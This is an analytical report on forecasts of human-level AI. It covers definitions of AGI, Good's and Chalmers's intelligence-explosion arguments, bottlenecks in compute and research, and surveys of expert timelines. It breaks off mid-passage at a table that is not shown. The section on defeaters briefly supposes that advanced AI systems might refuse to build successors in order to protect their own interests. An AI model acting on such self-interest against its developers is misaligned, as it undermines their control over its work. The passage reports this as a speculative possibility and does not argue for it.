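# When human-level AI might arrive: the assumptions and bottlenecks in arguments for a near-term singularity

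## What an AI timeline claims and what a bottleneck does to it

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually that of a human. Human-level AI is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people do. Companies and governments use timelines to decide how much to invest and how urgently to prepare. Every timeline rests on assumptions about what AI research needs (chips, electricity, money, ideas) and whether the supply will last. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits progress even when the other inputs are plentiful. Many disputes about dates come from disagreement about one particular bottleneck.

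A timeline is a probability distribution, though people tend to quote a single year from it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) pooled AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey and estimated a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could outdo human workers at every task. Newspapers print the median year, 2047, which leaves out the 10% chance that machines will reach that level by 2027 and the 50% chance that they will do so after 2047 or never.

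### The bar behind the date

Published dates for human-level AI differ partly because they use different definitions of it. A common definition covers only cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the abilities of a well-educated individual and excludes motor skills and touch, because it aims to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". It also explicitly makes no prediction about automation, so a system could meet this definition without eliminating any jobs. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues likewise hold that physical skills make a system more general but are not required for AGI.

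If the definition of human-level AI includes physical work, meeting it also requires capable robots. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" only for a system that solves unfamiliar problems in the real world, across many domains, about as well as capable humans do. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, as copied on Longterm Wiki, requires among other things that the AI be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. A program that could run a company but could not assemble the model would meet the cognitive standard and still fail this one.

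Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set an even stricter standard that includes price. AI must perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiply the probabilities of a series of steps in software, hardware and politics, each conditional on the steps before it, and arrive at 0.4% by 2043. They explicitly exclude "expensive superhuman AGI", so a machine that out-thought everyone alive but cost a thousand dollars an hour to run would not meet their definition.

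OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves room to argue about how much work counts as "most". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) repeats a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a different test, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take the later milestone to require economic deployment as well as capability. That may explain some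 of the gap, but probably not all of it, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply than workers could automate nearly all labour. Sarma and colleagues also note that a change of framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who counts the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) as AGI because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man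 named a definition or a test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, similarly argue that a claim in the journal *Nature* depends on redefining the term. These disputes don't settle what the systems can do, but they do mean that a date for AGI is close to useless unless it comes with a statement of what would count as AGI.

### Good's argument

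Some forecasts concern what happens after human level, and nearly all of them go back to one short argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had in mind a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The argument has three steps:

1. People build one such machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any person, and can design a machine better than itself.
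3. The better machine is a better designer still, so the improvement repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI ability because AI improves the AI that does the improving. The philosopher David Chalmers fills a small gap in the second step in a paper that restates the argument. People designed the first machine, so it is within the range of what people can design. A designer better than any person can go beyond that range, and so can design a machine better than itself.

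The word "singularity" came later, and people use it to mean different things. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense (technological change so fast that nobody can foresee the consequences), a strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a core sense, which is Good's explosion whether or not anything becomes infinite. This report uses the core sense, meaning the arrival of far-superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion.

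Chalmers takes the arithmetic behind the strict sense from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

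Good's third step has a more important gap. Even if each machine can design a better one, it doesn't follow that the new machine will be much better. If the second machine is 10% more capable than the first, the third 5% more capable than the second, the next 2.5%, and so on, capability keeps improving forever but never reaches 22% above the first machine's. An explosion requires gains that stay large enough from one generation to the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) challenges the argument at this point for relying on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

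The argument also includes no date, so scarcity can delay both the first machine and the step from each machine to its successor.

### Compute, and why better methods count as more of it

Today's AI systems learn by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the parameters, until they predict their training data well. The arithmetic that this takes is the training compute, and its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. (Hardware speed has a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second.) For language models Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the approximation

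C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 33 hours for it, at full speed.

A laboratory pays to train a model once, but every use of the model takes more compute, so the expense grows with the number of copies running. This is why the bar that includes price is so much harder to meet, since a laboratory may train a system successfully and still find it too expensive to use. The compute needed to run models also matters for Good's argument, because the machines that do a laboratory's research use chips that could otherwise train their successors.

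Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less compute. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed test score halved about every eight months, though the data would also fit anything from 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers the initial training run but leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning, and it does not measure the present pace of progress.

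Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose that two years after training the small model, the laboratory uses ten times as much compute, and methods have improved at the eight-month rate. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has then halved three times, a factor of eight. Physical compute is now 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and effective compute is 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 80 times what the laboratory used for the small model. With the old methods, it would have needed that much physical compute to train an equally good model.

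If the laboratory cannot get any more chips, it may gain less than the factor of eight that the multiplication leaves it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale. If so, some of what looked like a steady flow of ideas was a by-product of steadily rising budgets, and progress would slow in a laboratory that kept its old chips. This is far from proven, because the evidence is an extrapolation, but it is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that holds chips fixed and assumes algorithms will keep improving at their old speed.

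### Delay, ceiling and drag

"Progress will run into a shortage of X" can mean several things, and they have very different consequences for the date.

A bottleneck causes a delay when it stops progress for a time and then lets it resume at its normal speed. The forecast date moves back by the length of the wait, however far away it was, and the rest of the forecast stands. If the only problem were that a new data centre had to wait two years for its electricity connection, the forecaster should add two years.

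A limit is a ceiling if it keeps AI below the bar for human-level AI, however long we wait, until somebody finds a way around it. Whether a limit is a ceiling depends on where the bar is set. Clumsy robot hands, for example, could keep AI below a bar that includes physical work forever but make no difference to a bar that covers only cognitive work.

A bottleneck that acts as a drag slows progress without stopping it, so the delay grows with the amount of progress still needed. A car that travels at 75 kilometres an hour instead of 100 because it is towing a caravan loses one hour over 300 kilometres and two hours over 600. Similarly, a drag that adds one year to a three-year forecast adds ten years to a thirty-year forecast. People who expect AGI soon can therefore accept that such a bottleneck is real and hardly change their date.

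Drag has a stranger effect on a process that speeds itself up. If each generation in Yudkowsky's series also needs six months for manufacturing the new chips, which faster designers can't shorten, the generations take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months, and so on, never less than six months. Ten of them take about nine years instead of just under four. The sum no longer converges, so there is no singularity in the strict sense, but the machines at the end of those nine years are still about a thousand times as fast as the first ones. Anyone who argues that a slow physical step "prevents" a singularity needs to say which sense of the word they mean.

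### Growing inputs and uninterrupted work

Sarma and colleagues concede that their analysis largely assumes investment and improvement will continue on their present course. AI has been through "winters" before, when research slowed drastically, and they say another could be caused by a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation.

The items in that list threaten two separate assumptions. The first is that the inputs (chips, power, data, researchers and workable ideas) keep growing, which would be false if there were a plateau or a compute shortage. The second is that nothing interrupts the work, as backlash, regulation, wars or disasters could. Tighter credit fits under either, because a financial crisis is an event but does its harm by cutting off inputs. Anyone can check the first assumption by counting chips and power stations and projecting them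 a few years ahead, but the chance of a war or a ban is a political judgement on which AI researchers have no special authority.

80,000 Hours (2025), a careers-advice charity that thinks AGI by 2030 is quite possible, expects limits on inputs to take effect by about 2030, after which progress "could seriously slow down" if AGI has not yet arrived. It separately lists recession, pandemic and great-power war as events that might bring those limits forward. On this view, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is highest over the next few years and lower afterwards, which a single median year does not show.

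Forecasters sometimes state one assumption in the question and leave another open. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) told the experts they surveyed to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The answers are therefore conditional forecasts, which hold only if that condition is met. The instruction rules out war and catastrophe, but it leaves each expert free to expect a shortage of chips or not to think about chips at all.

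The eight cases below start with arguments and surveys that disregard interruptions, then move to forecasts that rely on the growth of computing power. They continue with objections that something necessary is scarce (workable software, energy, a body, computing power for research). They end with a 2026 assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the forecasts revised after it.

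## Chalmers's argument that superintelligence follows unless something prevents it

Good's argument leaves open when the first machine will arrive and what might stop it from building a better one. In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument with a time limit and an escape clause on every step:

1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
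3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, judged only by what it does, so it need not be conscious. This is a lower bar than AGI, because the average human could not do most specialists' jobs. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on research could be a defeater.

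Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He made these limits generous because earlier writers had been much bolder. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later dropped). With these limits, the argument could be sound even if human-level AI arrived in 2250 and superintelligence in 2330, so someone who thinks AGI by 2030 is absurd can still accept every premise.

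These limits are the latest dates, though, and Chalmers's own estimate was earlier. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before about 2040. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in a commentary on the paper, infers from the word "centuries" that superintelligence will not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive. That doesn't follow, because "within centuries" doesn't rule out an earlier arrival.

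### Reaching human level

Chalmers expects human-level AI mainly because of brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions follow laws. He thinks people will be able to emulate this machine within centuries, and he counts an emulation that behaves like a person as AI.

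Several critics of AI have argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the artificial system needn't be an ordinary computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes. A critic can still hold that something non-physical steers the brain and can't be copied. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim.

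In his 2012 reply to a symposium on the paper, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for emulation to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well, another century for whatever other structure in the brain matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings, which comes to about 2300. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and means them to be conservative, but an argument that allows until 2300 for emulation does not support a forecast of AI in the 2030s.

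His other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weakened by a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to wonder how hard it was, so we would find ourselves on one whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence of how easily it evolves than it seems. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in the symposium and pointed out that intelligence also evolved separately in octopuses, which is evidence that it isn't so rare and isn't subject to the same selection effect. Chalmers agreed but thought the doubts serious enough to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation to support the premise.

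Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them, so he distrusted forecasts that extend trends in hardware. He also acknowledged that AI had a long record of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. Many of those predictions had been reasonable when people made them, which in his view made their failure more informative. His remark that nobody had come close predates large language models, but his more general point that better hardware does not supply the necessary algorithms still holds.

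### From human level to superintelligence

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as he puts it, better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers could improve the algorithm that produced a human-level system or train the system for longer.

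Brain emulation, by contrast, is not clearly extendible, because making an already accurate emulation more accurate doesn't make it smarter. This is awkward for Chalmers, because emulation gives the best support for the arrival of AI but the least for the step from AI to AI+. He answers that emulations would still help people find an extendible method, since researchers could run them faster than brains, run many at once, or alter them to see what happens. That is plausible, but the step to AI+ would then depend on further research, and nobody knows how long that would take.

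Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked this part of the argument in the symposium. In *Introduction*, a survey of the contributions, guest editor Awret (2012) reports that McDermott held that neither hardware nor software is reliably extendible, partly because breakthroughs in hardware design are unpredictable. McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the step to AI+ needs only a small extension, enough to surpass the most intelligent human, and that later systems would find new methods of their own.

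The step from AI+ to AI++ is a more careful version of Good's argument. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, and that each system can create another that exceeds it by at least as much. Enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is also 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

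The thesis only has to hold until systems reach AI++, for which Chalmers mentions 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold. At 10% per generation, reaching it takes 49 generations. If "within decades" means thirty years, which is a fair reading, each generation can last only about seven months. To get this speed, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. But faster thinking does not speed up manufacturing. If every generation needed new chips that took two years to make, the 49 generations would take 98 years, so superintelligence would still arrive, but not soon after AI+.

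A parody by Chalmers is a good test of the proportionality thesis. He based it on a remark by a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley, who said that what is true of designing AI may also be true of teaching people. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". People have been training teachers for a very long time, and no such explosion has happened. Chalmers suspects that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that the limits of the human brain would make the gains shrink. He says a defender of the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI is different. It may well be, since a designer, unlike a teacher, can replace the hardware. But the parody has the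 same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish that there will be an explosion.

### Obstacles inside and outside the argument

Chalmers groups possible obstacles to a singularity by the part of the argument they would undermine. Structural obstacles would prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach such a limit.

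Chalmers takes more seriously the objection that returns might diminish, with each generation gaining less than the one before. He responds with the example of Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. The difference in ability between Turing and an average human was small on any scale that also includes mice, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. If small differences in designers lead to large differences in designs, gains could grow from one generation to the next. Awret reports that another contributor, Igor Aleksander, expected diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers was nevertheless disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

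Chalmers also has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on the thesis. Even if no better algorithms exist, machines could get faster and more numerous. He imagines a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved over five years. Such a system might be no smarter than its individual members, but people would find it about as hard to keep up with as a superintelligence.

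Correlation obstacles concern whether gains in one ability bring gains in others. Chalmers can state his argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, as long as some ability, such as programming, can improve itself. If AI systems that program well can write systems that program even better, programming ability will explode, but this matters to the rest of the world only if the ability to do science or wage war rises with it. Chalmers considers the strength of such links an open question. He adds that the obstacle is easier to overcome because a system that is very good at designing systems need not be a good scientist if it can design one.

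Defeaters leave the capacity to build more intelligent systems intact but stop anyone from using it. Chalmers divides them into situational and motivational defeaters. Situational defeaters include disasters and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where nobody wants to build the next system, and active prevention, where people who try to build it are stopped. He considers the motivational kind the most likely. Humans might lose interest as the event approaches, or governments might ban the work. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, perhaps because they foresee that the successors would not serve their interests.

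Prevention would have to last, and Chalmers doubts it could. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point agreed, in a discussion with him, that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Chalmers also accepts that it takes only one AI+ that wants to build greater AI, provided that system is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to restrain it.

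### Whether the clause empties the claim

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009 and thought the clause about defeaters ruined it. In a blog post that the think tank IEET republished, he recounts that when somebody asked what defeaters were, Chalmers's answer covered more or less anything, human or natural, that could interfere with the development of AI. Pigliucci objects that the argument then amounts to saying that something is true unless something proves it false. He also complains that Chalmers defined none of his terms, gave no reasons for the premises, and extrapolated from the growth of computing power.

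The published paper answers most of these objections. In it, Chalmers defines his terms, gives supporting arguments, and rejects extrapolation from hardware. He also addresses the complaint about defeaters. He says the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity. But a defeater only stops systems from using a capacity they have, so his conclusion is false if they lack that capacity.

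Chalmers claims that intelligence will develop into superintelligence unless something prevents it, much as an acorn in good soil will grow into an oak unless something stops it. The "unless" clause doesn't make the claim automatically true, since the same claim about a pebble would be false. Chalmers would be wrong if nobody could ever emulate a brain or build AI in any other way, or if returns diminished steeply just above the human level, even in a peaceful world where people were determined to build superintelligence.

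Prinz calls the qualified conclusion "a substantive claim", although he is sometimes grouped with Pigliucci on this point. He objects that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, so a reader who ignores the qualification will be too confident. He then gives a reason to expect a defeater. If superintelligence is likely, he argues, it has probably arisen already, and superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that we probably live in one. Our creators would then have a motive to destroy us before we became a threat. Prinz adds that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might kill us first.

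Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, the way a scientist leaves a program running overnight, and that their creators could find ways to keep them contained, in which case we would be no danger to anyone. About the ordinary catastrophes, he wrote "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and accepted the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. He thereby conceded Prinz's point about that clause. Chalmers does not estimate how likely it is that defeaters will be absent, so his argument does not show how likely superintelligence is.

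Pigliucci's complaint has some force when it comes to scarce resources. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line between a lack of capacity and circumstances that prevent its use is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. He says this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants a date for superintelligence, because counting shortages as defeaters would set aside the very bottlenecks that forecasters disagree about. Suppose that AI+ systems know how to design their successors but cannot get the electricity to train them. If that counts as a defeater, the shortage is no objection to the argument, however long it lasts.

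Chalmers briefly discusses how likely such shortages are. He observes that most feedback loops in nature peter out because a resource such as energy runs short. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and those systems to find new ways of using energy. He gives no figures for either claim.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Thorstad is willing to suppose that general intelligence is a sensible concept and that machines may come close to human intelligence. But he denies that there is good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth to follow, ending with machines far more intelligent than us. He calls the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the later journal version. "Undersupported" fits his argument better, since he mainly tries to show that defenders of the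 singularity have not met their burden of proof.

If intelligence grew at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty. Thorstad regards even the faster rate as too slow for what most writers mean by an explosion, and says they usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence approaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

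Chalmers needs much less than this. A thousandfold increase in twenty years would count as "soon after" by his definition, so steady doubling would be enough. But he does need growth to continue for long enough, so Thorstad's warning applies to him too. A fast start is poor evidence that growth will stay fast over many orders of magnitude. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

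His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back: the easy fish go first. Economists measure the effect as research productivity, the output that a given amount of research yields. Thorstad gives these examples:

- **Drugs.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. In the 2000s it yielded less than one.
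- **Crops.** Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in yields per acre fell by 15%. Each unit of growth therefore cost nearly twice as much research.
- **Computer chips.** Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of chips doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that between 1971 and 2014 research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen. The doublings continued because the industry put vastly more people and money into research.

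The chip data are the most relevant, because defenders of the singularity have often cited Moore's law. The research needed to keep Moore's law going doubled about every ten years, although from outside the process looks self-sustaining. Thorstad concludes that this growth in research cannot continue.

He also responds to Chalmers's example of Turing. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, one of his objections is that the example is a single observation at one level of intelligence, while the proportionality thesis has to hold across a long series of levels. That seems right, since the example makes high returns plausible just above the human level but is not evidence about returns in much later generations.

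### If AI supplies the researchers

In all of Thorstad's examples, people did the research, and the results, such as better varieties of wheat, did not produce more researchers. If AI systems do the research on chips and algorithms, better chips and algorithms lead to more research, which changes the implications of Thorstad's data. He correctly notes that falling research productivity is compatible with AI researchers having cognitive advantages over people, but the outcome then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

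Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the research needed per doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took roughly 14% more work than the one before. The same increase can be applied to Yudkowsky's series, in which programs design the chips they run on and the first doubling takes two years. The programs then work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 14% more work, so it needs 1.14 years instead of one. The infinite series now adds up to about four years and eight months, compared with four years if ideas never got harder to find. The eighteenfold fall in productivity therefore delays the programs by only eight months, although it looked very damaging when humans did the research.

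The calculation assumes that doubling the hardware doubles the research, which Thorstad also disputes. The forum *Summary* reports that the number of transistors on a circuit has grown 33-millionfold in fifty years, and nobody thinks that computers are 33 million times as intelligent as they were. But the feedback can continue even if research grows much more slowly than hardware. Each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, so the pace holds steady if each one also adds 14% to the research that the programs can do, and it accelerates if they gain more. A 33-millionfold increase is about 25 doublings, and a 14% gain from each would multiply research ability by only about 26. Nobody has measured whether programs gain more or less than 14%. The estimate that each doubling takes 14% more work comes from one industry over 43 years, so it may not apply to AI algorithms.

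Replacing human researchers with AI programs does much less to weaken Thorstad's objections about bottlenecks and physical resources. The calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking, so programs that work twice as fast finish in half the time. But chip designers also have to wait for factories to be built and test chips to come back, and a program that thinks a thousand times faster waits just as long. Programs that do research also need chips and electricity to run, so adding more of them uses up resources they need for their experiments.

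## Surveys and forecasts that assume research is not interrupted

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask respondents to assume that nothing serious interrupts science, so they don't measure how likely Chalmers's defeaters are. The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, and includes the 2023 survey with the median date of 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

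The 2047 date is therefore conditional on research not being interrupted, so a researcher who felt sure of a nuclear war in 2035 could give the same answer as a colleague who expected a century of peace. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) states that all its dates carry this condition, but later accounts tend to omit it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the newest dates without it.

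Earlier polls set this condition before the series began. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a 2011 conference with the words "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and got a median of 2050. In their own 2012 and 2013 poll, Müller and Bostrom used the wording about disruption that AI Impacts later adopted. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and their median estimate was 2040 for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

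These two wordings exclude different things. A treaty against large training runs would not be a global catastrophe, so Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents should have allowed for one. It is much less clear whether a treaty would count as a "major negative disruption" of "human scientific activity", since the rest of science would continue and some people would welcome it. So nobody can tell whether the dates in the AI Impacts surveys already allow for regulation.

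The way survey answers are combined can also leave out doubts about whether human-level AI will ever arrive. Müller and Bostrom let people tick "never" instead of naming a year. Seven did so when asked for the date by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, and 28, about one in six, did so for the 90% date, but the published averages omit them. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to the survey answers. This curve spreads a total probability of 100% over future years, so it assumes that human-level AI will eventually arrive.

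### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. The sample sizes below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio. The dates are for high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as AI that can do every task.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
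| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical, so rewording cannot explain the change. The biggest jump came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

AI Impacts collected the answers behind the 2024 figures in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

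When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the dates were far later. The 50% date for automating every occupation was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is 56 years after the 2042 date for automating every task. These answers are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Quoting 2042 alone therefore gives only the earlier of two conflicting answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two questions as one, which must give a date between the two answers.

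The 2016 survey also asked whether Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents thought this likely or quite likely, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Many researchers evidently expected human-level AI but not an intelligence explosion.

A more recent poll gave even earlier dates, though from a much weaker sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years, so about two thirds thought it already existed or would within five years. But the poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which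 is a lower bar than doing every task that well, and 52% of respondents thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

### A panel that sets a different condition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and members of the public. The panel answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026, as the institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

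The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

AI Impacts' 2042 and the panel's 2050 are based on different bars for AI and different conditions, so the eight-year gap does not show that the panel is more cautious. AI Impacts asks people to assume that nothing disrupts science, which still allows for futures in which AGI takes two centuries. The panel's date is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. That excludes every future in which AGI comes later or never, whatever the reason, but includes those in which a war delays AGI by twenty years and it still arrives by 2100.

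The panel also estimated the chance that its condition holds, so its dates can be converted to unconditional ones. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, multiplied by a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 in that case, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065. The panel's unconditional median date is therefore between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057 if the probability rises in a straight line between the two. This is approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may not match any one person's consistent view.

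The panel was predicting whether more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists, which is different from predicting AGI itself. In a forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected that the institute had reported an earlier question of this type as if it gave the probability of the event itself, and the institute changed its wording. The distinction matters more for AGI than for most events, since people already disagree about whether it has arrived.

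### Adding the chance of a collapse

AI Impacts did not ask how likely research is to continue without interruption, so converting its dates into unconditional forecasts requires an assumption about interruptions. Suppose 2042, 16 years away, is the correct median date for a world without interruptions. In the simplest model, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. A 50% chance within 16 years then corresponds to a rate of ln 2 / 16 = 0.0433 a year. Suppose also that a collapse that permanently ends AI research occurs at a rate of 0.01, or about 1%, a year.

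AGI and the collapse are now in a race, because AGI arrives only if it comes first. The chance that it has arrived within *t* years is

P(t) = a / (a + c) × (1 − e^(−(a + c)t))

where *a* is the rate for AGI (0.0433) and *c* the rate for the collapse (0.01). The fraction a / (a + c) is the chance that AGI wins the race, which is 81%. The rest of the formula is the chance that one of the two has happened by year *t*. For 16 years, the result is 0.812 × 0.574 = 0.466, so the 50% chance falls to about 47%. The probability reaches 50% after just under 18 years, which moves the median from 2042 to 2044.

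A temporary disruption has a different effect. In the middle column of this table, the yearly risk is still 1%, but a disruption stops research for ten years, after which it resumes where it left off.

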